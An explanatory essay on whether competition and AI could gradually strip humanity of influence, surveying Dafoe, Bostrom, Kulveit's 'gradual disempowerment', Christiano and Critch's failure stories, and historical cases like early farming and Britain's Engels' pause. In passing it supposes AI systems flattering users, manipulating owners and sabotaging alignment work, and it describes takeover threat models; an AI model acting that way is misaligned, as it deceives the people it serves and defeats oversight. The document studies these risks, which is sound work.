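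These trends are weaker evidence against human choice than they look. Germany and Japan regained their old rates of growth under new constitutions, so a stable trend in output was compatible with very different politics. Chip makers spent years planning their research around shared roadmaps, so Moore's law was partly a result of their coordination. A system may resist change in one respect and allow it in others. Dafoe advises finding out where change is possible before spending effort on it, which seems right whether or not one accepts his larger theory.

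### What competition could remove in the long run

Bostrom took the argument furthest in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He questioned the belief that evolution tends towards more valuable forms of life, and imagined futures in which it kept producing complex and intelligent things while eliminating everything people care about. In one scenario, minds that run as software replace parts of themselves with more efficient modules bought from outside, until nothing conscious is left. In another, leisure, play and art use up resources without helping anyone compete, so those who give them up displace those who do not. Competition could produce either result even if nobody wanted it, and Bostrom argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits competition rewards.

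Alexander's essay takes its title from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, who gave the name of an ancient god, Moloch, to whatever makes civilisation so ugly. Alexander uses the name figuratively, because treating the system as an agent makes it obvious that no agent is there. *Notes From Moloch* reproduces his general principle that once one competitor learns to gain an advantage by sacrificing a value they all share, the rest must sacrifice it too or be replaced. The competitors end up as evenly matched as before, but they have all lost that value.

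In an earlier essay, also titled *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) calls this process "value erosion". People already worry that companies racing to build AI will cut corners on safety. Dafoe points out that the same reasoning applies to anything that reduces competitive performance, and he suggests that global economic competition may now be eroding privacy and relative equality. He fears that, in the long run, the countries, companies or AI systems that spread most successfully could lock in bad values.

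In his handbook chapter, Dafoe illustrates how much competitors might sacrifice with a model from auction theory in which every bidder pays, including the losers. With two rational bidders, each pays on average a third of the prize's expected value to them. If two states in a race each think that victory would be as much better than the present as nuclear war would be worse, each should be willing to accept about a 33 per cent chance of nuclear war. This figure is not a forecast, and because it is an average, some bidders would go higher. The model shows that competitors may take risks that would horrify most of the people they represent, even if they stop well short of sacrificing everything.

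The weakest part of these arguments is the claim that the loss is permanent. *Notes From Moloch* describes the sacrificed value as "gone forever", but the logic of the game doesn't require that. If adoption was reversible, the ten players could create an enforcer after they had all adopted. British factory owners once employed small children under this kind of pressure, and Parliament later banned much of the practice. For a loss to be permanent, competition would also have to destroy people's ability to create an enforcer, or replace the people who wanted one. Bostrom's scenarios do include such a replacement, because the minds that valued play no longer exist.

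### Social constructivists and the power of belief

From about the 1980s, many historians and sociologists of technology reacted against determinism. These social constructivists studied how particular technologies developed and found dead ends, detours and rival visions. The bicycle, for instance, did not have to look the way it does. Many of them also objected to determinism on political grounds. Dotson (2015), in this tradition, treats the belief that certain technologies are unavoidable as a product of social conditions and a barrier to democratic control. On this view, people who say they have no choice about a technology help to bring that situation about.

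Whether belief keeps such a system going depends on why people take part. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who disobeys or objects. Every citizen hates the rule but obeys because they expect the others to enforce it. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, points out that one person could admit over a family dinner that the rule is absurd. The relatives would agree and talk to their friends, and the rule would collapse. In this case, the constructivists are right that belief keeps the system going.

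The ten players are in a different position because each gains 3 more by adopting, even if they are all certain that everyone else will refrain. A change of belief alone would therefore not help. The constructivist objection is strong when people comply only because they expect others to, but weak when they would gain by defecting from any agreement.

People who want to do something anyway can blame their competitors for it. Dafoe cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing as an example of competitive logic. Zuckerberg planned to say that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, which may have been true but also served his interests as head of Facebook. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* makes a similar point about sweatshops: if the owners don't much care about their workers, bad conditions reflect what the owners want rather than a failure to coordinate. Such a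 case would fail the test that no one able to change course had chosen the outcome.

### Cooperation without a ruler

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected evidence that people can escape these traps without a government to fine them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water, some of which had managed them successfully for centuries. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best spots. They agreed on a list of named spots, assigned starting places by lot, and moved each boat to the next spot every day so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. Enforcement took almost no effort, because anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the fisher whose day it was.

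Ostrom found that in the arrangements that lasted, members knew who was entitled to use the resource, had a say in the rules, watched one another, and punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more severely. She showed that participants can sometimes enforce rules themselves without an outside authority, not that they can do without enforcement.

Her cases each involved only 50 to 15,000 people using a resource inside one country, and she also described fisheries where cooperation failed. A new technology often has developers and users in many countries, who may never meet and cannot see what the others are doing. Her work shows that people caught in this kind of competition are not always helpless, but it gives only limited reason to expect great powers to cooperate successfully.

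Repetition helps explain why cooperation can work. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that one-off dilemmas are rare in social life, and that people who will meet again have good reason to cooperate. Suppose that the ten players repeat their game, and that all of them refrain until someone adopts, after which they all adopt for good. A player who breaks ranks gains 3 at once and then gets −6 in every later round. If *p* is the chance that each round leads to another, the expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), so breaking ranks is a mistake when

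6*p*/(1 − *p*) > 3,

which is true whenever *p* is above one third. That is an easy condition to meet, and it requires no authority at all.

But it assumes that everyone sees the adoption immediately. If the others take five rounds to notice, *p* has to be above about 80 per cent. The threat is also clumsy, since the other players must harm themselves to punish one offender. It fails completely if the first adopter gains enough to eliminate the others, which is what governments fear about a decisive weapon. Repetition is best at sustaining restraint when adoption is easy to see and no lead is final.

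### When competitors have to please people

Competition has also given people much of what they want. A baker who sells bad bread loses customers to one who sells good bread, and a party that ignores voters may lose to one that listens. In his essay, Alexander accepts that competitors often strive for things people value. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* adds that real markets are far from the textbook case in which firms have no freedom. Companies can offer better conditions to attract workers, and rivals can merge, as PayPal and X.com did in 2000 when both feared that a financial crash would ruin them before either had won.

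This is a serious objection to any claim that competition erodes values in general. But competitors have reason to please only those whose money, work or support they need. Egg producers, for example, have to please the people who buy eggs, but not the hens. According to Dafoe, human wellbeing and liberty may have increased after industrialisation because factories, and later knowledge industries, made educated and free workers more productive, which made the countries that had them stronger. If that explanation is right, the benefits depended on the same things being good for a country's strength and for its people, and a technology that made workers less necessary could change that.

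### When competition leaves room for choice

Competition is weak when a society would lose little by refusing a technology, compared with what it has to spare. A rich company can refuse one on moral grounds when doing so would bankrupt a struggling company. Distance, strong defences and friendly neighbours give a country the same freedom, and Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era. He added that the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics almost everywhere.

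A society can also limit a technology more easily if having more of it soon stops giving an advantage. Once a country can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons, its three-hundredth warhead adds little, so it can agree to stop building without putting itself in much danger. Dafoe, summarising his work with Waqar Zaidi comparing nuclear weapons and AI, writes that AI may have no such point, because each advance could continue to bring a large strategic gain. They also expect dangerous uses of AI to be harder to separate from useful ones and harder for rivals to verify. A state that wanted to stop would then have to trust its rivals more while having more to lose if they cheated.

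## How AI could weaken human influence without a takeover

If people became freer and richer after industrialisation because strong countries needed educated and willing workers, a machine that could do those workers' jobs would put the gains at risk. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning to consumers, soldiers, officials and audiences. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI system ever tried to take power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

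1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these institutions need human work, money and cooperation.
3. AI will become able to do most of what the institutions need people for, and do it better or more cheaply.
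4. Competition rewards companies, governments and individuals who replace people with AI, so they will do it.
5. Institutions that need people less will respond to them less, and will drift away from what people want.
6. Drift in the economy, culture or the state makes drift in the other two worse.
7. So people will eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and will not get it back.

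Much depends on the second premise. Every economy and army so far has needed people, so we can easily credit elections and consumer choice with results that are due more to this need.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises, which support a gradual loss of human influence but provide little evidence about whether it would last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, and notes that dependence on AI need not lead to this. City dwellers, for example, depend completely on farmers but are not ruled by them.

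### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to show how an economy can serve people without anyone directing it. Anyone in a rich country with a few dollars can buy one, because farmers, hauliers and baristas want to earn money and coffee drinkers have earned money themselves. People are on both sides of most transactions. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.

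Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still decided what to calculate. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2018 that AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work, which would leave displaced workers without harder tasks to move to. If workers then earned less, they would spend less, and producers would have less reason to make what workers want.

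Companies would have several reasons to replace human workers with AI. They can copy an AI worker for the cost of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but face few equivalents for AI. Someone who expects machines to do accountancy in ten years has little reason to study it, so human skill may decline before machines can do the work. In an illustrative model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete, so a government that relied on falling wages as a warning would notice the problem late.

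Human influence could begin to weaken while people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working alone will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, important work may start to reflect values that even their human members would not have chosen alone.

Korinek and Stiglitz also considered a return of Malthusian conditions, in which population growth pushes wages down to the cost of staying alive. AI workers could multiply far faster than people. If one cost $1 an hour to run, no employer would pay a person more than that for the same work, so a person would earn $8 for an eight-hour day. If food and shelter cost $20 a day, the person could not live on wages, however productive the economy was. The $20 might also rise, since data centres add to the demand for land and energy. This would happen only if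 AI could replace nearly all human work. If enough patients insist on a human nurse, nurses' wages need not fall to $8 a day.

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) presents a formal model that adds less than it seems to. It defines human economic power as people's share of all labour income and shows that share collapsing as AI labour expands. But the collapse follows largely from the model's assumption that wages fall exponentially. The definition also leaves out the main objection to the argument, which is that people could keep economic power through income from capital. Under this definition, a person living comfortably on dividends has no economic power at all.

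### Culture

Recipes, religions and political ideas have always needed people to pass them on. Many spread because they helped the people who adopted them. Harmful ones spread too, but a belief that destroyed every community that held it would disappear with those communities. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people roughly limited how harmful a culture could become, and that AI could remove the limit by writing, recommending and eventually consuming much of the culture in circulation.

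One example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and Sydney spread mostly through people who found it interesting, so the case shows only that a pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily.

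People also have good reasons to let AI into their lives. A chatbot can offer unlimited patience and affection, and once friends and colleagues communicate largely through AI, anyone who refuses to use it misses out. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, some of whose artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people than ever, while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

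*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a detailed online critique, replies that people would still be the audience, and that producers would have to please them if they kept their money. People exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. This kind of correction works best when the damage shows quickly. People went on copying smokers for decades, partly because lung cancer takes so long to appear.

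### The state

Rulers have needed their subjects to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. Kulveit and colleagues say that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan, for example, had to educate their people to compete economically, and that this helped lead to democracy roughly two generations later.

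States that rely on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Their governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army without taxing people much, and they tend to be less accountable. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in the source of revenue. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, so its example is limited evidence about a state that needs hardly anyone.

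Governments depend on people for force as well as money. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats its soldiers' families risks a coup. Automated police and weapons would remove both checks. If AI systems drafted and interpreted laws, those laws might also become too complicated for citizens to use without AI help.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole. If ordinary people lose that leverage, he writes, the implicit social contract may stop working.

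### When drift spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions that still serve people may not be able to correct those that don't, because influence between institutions works in both directions. A state can regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain a state, but companies can also change both laws and attitudes, as tobacco companies used their money to do for decades. A remedy in one area can also weaken people's influence in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it.

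A small model shows what the argument needs. Suppose that the economy, culture and the state have each drifted by the same amount from what people want. Each year people correct a fifth of the drift in each, but each also picks up new drift equal to a fraction *k* of the drift in each of the other two. The drift is then multiplied every year by

1 − 0.2 + 2*k*.

If *k* is 0.05, the multiplier is 0.9, and about 12 per cent of the drift remains after twenty years. If *k* is 0.15, the multiplier is 1.1, and the drift becomes nearly seven times as large over the same period. Drift therefore grows only if it spreads faster than people correct it, and nobody knows either rate.

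Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse, which in the model would be like setting the correction to zero. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that their fifth premise is about correction itself. If *k* stays at 0.05 but the share of drift that people correct each year falls from 20 per cent to below 10, drift that used to die out begins to grow. This is probably the best version of their argument, because they can accept that the checks work today.

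### Earlier versions of the argument

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). It is fairly easy to find out by trial and error what will persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It is much harder to help him work out whether electing her would lead to the kind of society he wants, because nobody can measure success soon enough to learn from it. Machine learning is very good at the first kind of task, so Christiano expected it to increase whatever people could measure, at the expense of what they cared about. Police forces, for instance, might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints.

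For a while people would notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become so complicated that they needed AI to choose measures too, and they would have to judge that AI by yet another measure. Christiano thought people might never all agree that something had gone wrong, since they really would be getting richer. In the second part of his story, AI systems that seek influence cause a sudden breakdown, which is closer to a conventional takeover. He presented both parts as what happens if researchers fail to make AI do what its users intend, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think that succeeding at this would not be enough.

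Andrew Critch moved the emphasis from AI systems to the competition between their users. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagined a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another. The companies give people cheap goods and generous retirement packages, grow too fast for regulators to follow, and finally use up resources such as farmland and oxygen that people need and machines do not. Critch's versions of the story differ in whether managers or engineers automate their jobs first and whether banks fall behind or automate themselves, but they all end the same way.

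He called this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends towards the same result whoever carries out the steps. For example, a group walking to a restaurant will get there even if one member wanders off and different people take the lead. Critch argued that people can predict where such a process is heading, without knowing the details, by finding the pressure that keeps it going. However, he wrote all the versions himself, so their agreement shows what he expects and is not independent evidence for it. Competition alone also does not explain the ending, because shareholders need air too, and a company that really served them would have no reason to use it up. In Critch's story, even the companies' boards can no longer tell whom the companies are serving.

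### Harms that add up to a collapse

Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will work well for somebody or something else, whereas Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, fears that they will stop working. Her accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI gradually make society less able to absorb shocks, until an event it would once have survived causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

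Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, and criminals use household devices as a way in. Governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer believe anything they read cannot agree on what to do. Governments busy with crises at home fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

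| | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Institutions replace people because AI does the work better or more cheaply | Separate harms, such as fraud, surveillance and job losses, weaken society |
| Pace | Slow throughout | Slow at first, then sudden |
| End state | Institutions function but do not serve people | Institutions break down |
| What is hard to foresee | The details, more than the direction | How the harms will combine, and what will trigger the collapse |

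Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, partly because countries could help one another with vaccines and supplies.

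Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this difficulty makes monitoring more important, and wants regulators in different fields to share data and watch for thresholds. That would help with harms people already know how to measure, but finding a threshold before anyone has crossed it is much harder.

Amodei states the worry about unknown effects more directly in the section that ends his essay's survey of risks. It covers "indirect effects", meaning problems that might follow from AI going well. If AI compresses a century of scientific progress into a decade, that century's side effects will arrive in a decade too. He says nobody can list unknown unknowns, but he gives examples of the kind of thing to watch for. Attempts to increase human intelligence might make people unstable or hungry for power. An AI might invent a religion and convert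 millions, or tell people what to do at every moment, so that they lived well but without freedom. People might also fail to find a purpose once their work had no economic value.

Amodei hopes that trustworthy AI will help anticipate such problems, but admits that this is not guaranteed. His examples show how varied the surprises might be, though he does not argue that they would be permanent or that people would be unable to respond. His point about speed is more useful because it applies to effects nobody has thought of. If harms arrive ten times faster while legislatures work at their usual pace, a law that would once have been timely may come too late.

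These worries therefore differ in whether people foresaw the main effects. Christiano, Critch and others have described for years how workers and taxpayers might lose their leverage, so if that happens, it will be mainly a failure of coordination. Kasirzadeh's trigger, Amodei's indirect effects and much of what might happen to culture would be failures of foresight.

### Whether owners and voters would keep control

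People can lose their wages and still own property. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to whoever owns them. If the law let AI systems earn and keep money, people could tax it. Suppose AI systems received 80 per cent of all income, and a government taxed that income at 50 per cent and gave the proceeds to people. People would have the other 20 per cent plus 40 per cent from the tax, or 60 per cent in all. A tax of at least 50 per cent would leave people with at least half of all income, whatever share AI systems received. Competition does not obviously push towards letting AI systems own property, since an owner can let an AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits.

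Kulveit and colleagues give several replies, including Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who owned much of the country at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs who owned the fast-growing parts of the economy. The aristocrats mostly remained rich, so the comparison is better evidence that people could lose relative influence than that they could become destitute. Korinek and Stiglitz raised the more serious possibility that people would become too weak to defend their property rights. Those rights are worth little if courts and police stop enforcing them, and the tax in the example works only if the state is still willing to collect it and pass it on.

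Owners might also keep their rights but lose the ability to use them. Christiano imagined investors who try to change the world with their profits, but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, discusses corporations that would be run by AI systems and owned by people, and considers the objection that these would speed up disempowerment. It answers that AI will become a larger part of the economy in any case, and that a human owner has little reason to let an AI spend the company's assets on the AI's own aims. The second point applies only if the owner finds out about the spending.

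Property would in any case protect only people who owned a lot of it. The critique accepts that most people might lose their influence, since states would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they did not need. Its author expects a few owners, executives and officials to end up with extreme power, and finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would also lose control. That might be hardly better for most people, but it would be a different problem from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a small group would still be able to change course but would choose not to.

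The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He thinks humanity as a whole will lose power by default, even if AI does what its users want, because people will voluntarily hand over more and more decisions. But people can sometimes hand over decisions without losing control, as a shepherd does with a dog. The critique argues that AI which really served people might achieve their goals better than they could themselves. Whether they kept control would depend on whether they could still change the goals, or take the decisions back if they disliked the results.

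### Whether people would notice and respond

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that leaders who could ask a truthful and very capable AI where things were heading would presumably learn that they were about to lose power. Cooperation would be easier because these leaders would be few, would deal with one another repeatedly and could use AI to help them negotiate. Since the process would be gradual, they could also wait and respond to problems as they appeared. The author suspects that partial alignment would not last long, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment and would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

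The same critique contains a good answer to these points. In the future it imagines, there are about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller companies adapt their models for customers. Many customers prefer an AI that flatters them. People who profit from giving AI more freedom adopt beliefs that justify it, such as the view that an AI's projects are as worthwhile as anyone else's. The technical problem has been solved and truthful AI is still for sale, but too few people want to buy it, and most dismiss its warnings as an attack on their way of life.

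Waiting may also weaken the response. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a chain in which people delegate to AI because it is faster, lose their skills through lack of practice, and then find it harder to resist further delegation. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including AI systems, would not want them reversed.

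Jedlička thinks such accounts treat people as onlookers. People have repeatedly organised to resist technological upheaval, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

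This is a strong objection to the idea of a smooth decline towards disempowerment, but a weaker reason to expect that people would regain control. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. A society can go through violent conflict and still end up with the technology. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people have the most power to resist before AI can replace them, when the danger is hardest to prove. This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma. Differences between countries may not last either. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind those that do not, as in Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition.

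### Whether slow adoption would leave enough time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades. In their account, building useful products is slower than improving AI methods, and organisations take longer still to adopt those products and reorganise around them. Factory owners similarly took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories. The argument is about adoption, so rapid progress in laboratories does not refute it.

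Slow adoption would help most with failures of foresight, because people would have time to see side effects in one industry before the next adopted the technology. It would help less with failures of coordination. The fishing crews, for example, would gain little from an extra ten years. A technology can also become entrenched over time. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues requires only that the change continue in one direction, not that it be fast.

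Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer to this than delay. They expect people to spend more of their working lives supervising AI, and companies to want this because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect companies that insist on close human supervision to lose to those that do not. Each could be right at a different time. Suppose that human reviewers cost $5,000 for every thousand decisions an AI makes, that each mistake costs the company $1,000, and that the reviewers catch half of the mistakes. If the AI makes twenty mistakes in a thousand decisions, the reviewers save the company $10,000, twice what they cost. If a better AI makes only two, they save $1,000, and the company would do better without them.

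The company counts only the mistakes that cost it money. Reviewers might also have noticed harms to other people or a slow change in the AI's aims, but nobody would still be paying them to look for these. A government could require every company to keep its reviewers, much as a fine solved the problem of the ten players. It would then have to enforce the rule against companies that could save $4,000 per thousand decisions by breaking it.

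## What the histories of farming and industrialisation show

Nobody can yet check a forecast of how AI will affect human influence, but farming and industrialisation have already happened. Both changed almost everything about ordinary life, and nobody planned either. Some writers cite them as warnings about uncontrolled technology, while others find them reassuring because few people today would choose to live as their foraging or peasant ancestors did.

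### What farming did to the first farmers

People in the Near East began farming more than ten thousand years ago, and people in several other regions, including China and Mexico, later started independently. Skeletons are the main evidence of how farming affected them. Children who are often ill or hungry grow into shorter adults, so a fall in average height suggests that childhood became harder.

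In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied the skeletons of 407 adults from central and south-eastern Europe. The oldest skeletons belonged to people who fished, hunted and gathered at the Iron Gates, a stretch of the Danube in Serbia. The rest came from farming communities.

| Period | Men's average height (skeletons) | Women's average height (skeletons) |
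|---|---|---|
| Foragers, about 7100–5800 BC | 171.2 cm (23) | 157.5 cm (27) |
| Early farmers, about 5300–4600 BC | 163.4 cm (76) | 152.0 cm (50) |
| Bronze Age farmers | 164.6 cm (54) | 154.4 cm (40) |
| Iron Age farmers | 163.5 cm (26) | 152.8 cm (32) |
| Early medieval farmers, about AD 800–850 | 166.6 cm (17) | 158.5 cm (23) |

The early farming men were almost 8 cm shorter and about 8 kg lighter than the foragers, and the women were 5.5 cm shorter. Women had caught up with the foragers by the ninth century AD. Men's average height was still lower, but that figure comes from only seventeen skeletons.

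Earlier studies of the same early farmers had found signs of frequent childhood illness. The women ate less animal protein than the men, had more tooth decay and died younger. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the general loss of height to a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine, and infections that spread more easily in permanent settlements.

These figures may exaggerate the harm. The Iron Gates foragers lived beside a river full of fish and were taller than foragers in western Europe, so Macintosh and colleagues warn against treating them as typical. Some of the fall in height could also have come from genetically shorter people moving in. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* estimated height from ancient DNA and found that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall, and that genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived. *An integrative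 skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (2022) combined evidence from bones and DNA and still concluded that early European farmers were probably less healthy.

Being shorter was not purely a loss either, because more of the body's energy may have gone into having children and less into growth. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, a study of the central Mediterranean, found that as farming spread, populations grew and women had children closer together.

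The pattern also varied by region. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found falling height in fourteen analyses, from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. But in some places people grew slightly taller before a long decline, and in others height stayed the same or rose. Some of the exceptions were communities that took up high-yield wet-rice farming. These findings suggest that farming made childhood harder in most of the places researchers have studied, but not all.

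### Why farmers could not go back

Farming feeds more people than foraging from the same land. Settled life also shortens the interval between births, as *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* notes, so populations tend to grow. Suppose a valley can feed either 1,000 foragers or 10,000 farmers, and its 1,000 foragers take up farming and then grow in number by half a per cent a year. The population grows by only five people in the first year, but it reaches 2,000 after about 140 years and 10,000 after about 460. If those 10,000 people then decided that foraging had been the better life, the valley could feed only 1,000 of them as foragers.

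Writers often call this a ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. It is an extreme form of entrenchment, because going back would have starved most people. Yet no single generation's decision ruled out going back, since each generation only had a few more children than the last.

Farming took a long time to become irreversible. At the Iron Gates, foragers and farmers lived side by side for at least a thousand years, and they met and traded. People had reasons to hesitate before taking up farming. Among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm today, people who spend more time farming have less leisure, according to *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*. A family that disliked farming could leave while there was still open land nearby.

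The political scientist James C. Scott emphasised this freedom in *Against the Grain* (2017), pointing out that people in Mesopotamia grew crops and lived in villages for thousands of years before the first states appeared there. He argued that those states depended on grain because it is easy to tax. Wheat and barley ripen above ground at a predictable time, and officials can measure, store and transport the harvest, whereas a farmer can leave a root crop in the soil until the tax collector has gone. Early states relied heavily on forced labour and had trouble keeping their subjects, and Scott suspected that some city walls served partly to keep taxpayers in. He thought many people may have been better off after such a state collapsed.

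If Scott was right, farming made hierarchy possible but rulers imposed it, so part of the harm was somebody's choice. His evidence is weakest on what happened to the people who left, because few of them kept written records.

The spread of farming is a closer match to the fear that no one will be in control. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed autocracy, slavery, disease and a sharper division between men's and women's roles among farming's likely effects. He thought these would have been hard to predict and the change was probably too slow for people to notice. If average height fell by 8 cm over a thousand years, for example, each generation would have been only about 2 mm shorter than its parents.

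Farming therefore does well on the first three of the four tests, because people did not foresee its main effects, nobody who could have changed course chose them, and nobody had power over enough people to prevent them. If a village had refused to farm, its farming neighbours would soon have outnumbered it.

It is harder to say whether the results lasted after people regretted them, because the first farmers left no writing and after a few centuries nobody remembered any other life. Poor health lasted for thousands of years but eventually improved, and people today who know how farming harmed the first farmers mostly do not want to undo it. Farming is therefore a strong example of lasting harm, though a weak one of permanent harm.

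### The Engels' pause

Industrialisation took generations instead of millennia, and people at the time wrote about it, so the evidence is better. The economic historian Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, traces its inventions to Britain's high wages. In 1770 a labour-saving spinning machine was profitable in England but not in countries where labour was cheap. Once machines had made yarn cheap, demand for handloom weavers rose, and they enjoyed a golden age around 1800. Their high pay then gave inventors a reason to perfect the power loom, and the weavers' earnings collapsed.

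Inventors could take away workers' livelihoods without wishing them any harm. In 1820 handloom weavers made up a tenth of the male workforce. Many kept weaving for less and less money because it was the trade they knew. Others moved into the remaining hand trades and pushed down pay there. Women who made lace by hand also lost their living. They could make about five meshes a minute, while the steam-powered machines of the 1850s made 40,000. The price of a square yard of lace fell from 100 shillings to sixpence.

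In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared what workers as a whole produced with what their wages could buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent, but the average real wage by only 12 per cent. He named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. In the sixty years after 1840, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

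In Allen's explanation, new techniques increased the demand for capital, so profits rose from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent in the mid-nineteenth. Owners invested much of this money. Once investment had caught up with what the new techniques required, wages rose along with productivity. If this is right, the pause in wage growth ended largely without anyone directing it. The recovery also depended on factories needing workers, and AI might remove that need.

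The economic historian Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of Allen's account. He corrects Allen's figure for output and points to higher wage estimates from Gregory Clark and from Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. Allen took his figure of 12 per cent for real wage growth from the economist Charles Feinstein, and Crafts calculates that Allen's own price index would have given 18 per cent.

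| What grew between 1780 and 1840 | Estimated growth |
|---|---|
| Output per worker (Allen) | 46% |
| Output per worker (Crafts's correction) | 39% |
| Real wages (Feinstein) | 12% |
| Real wages (Feinstein's pay data, Allen's prices) | 18% |
| Real wages (Humphries and Weisdorf) | 35% |
| Real wages (Clark) | 46.5% |

Clark's figures show no pause. Allen rejects them, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them either. Crafts's main objection concerns how national income was divided. He argues that labour's share should be calculated by adjusting wages for the prices of what Britain produced, not what workers bought. The two sets of prices differed because factory goods such as cotton cloth, much of it for export, became cheap. By this measure labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, and profits grew at the expense of landowners.

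Crafts also doubts that employers had large gains to keep, because output per worker rose by only about 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820. The population was growing three times as fast as it had earlier in the eighteenth century. Judging by earlier experience, he estimates that population growth this fast should have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small increase was a good result.

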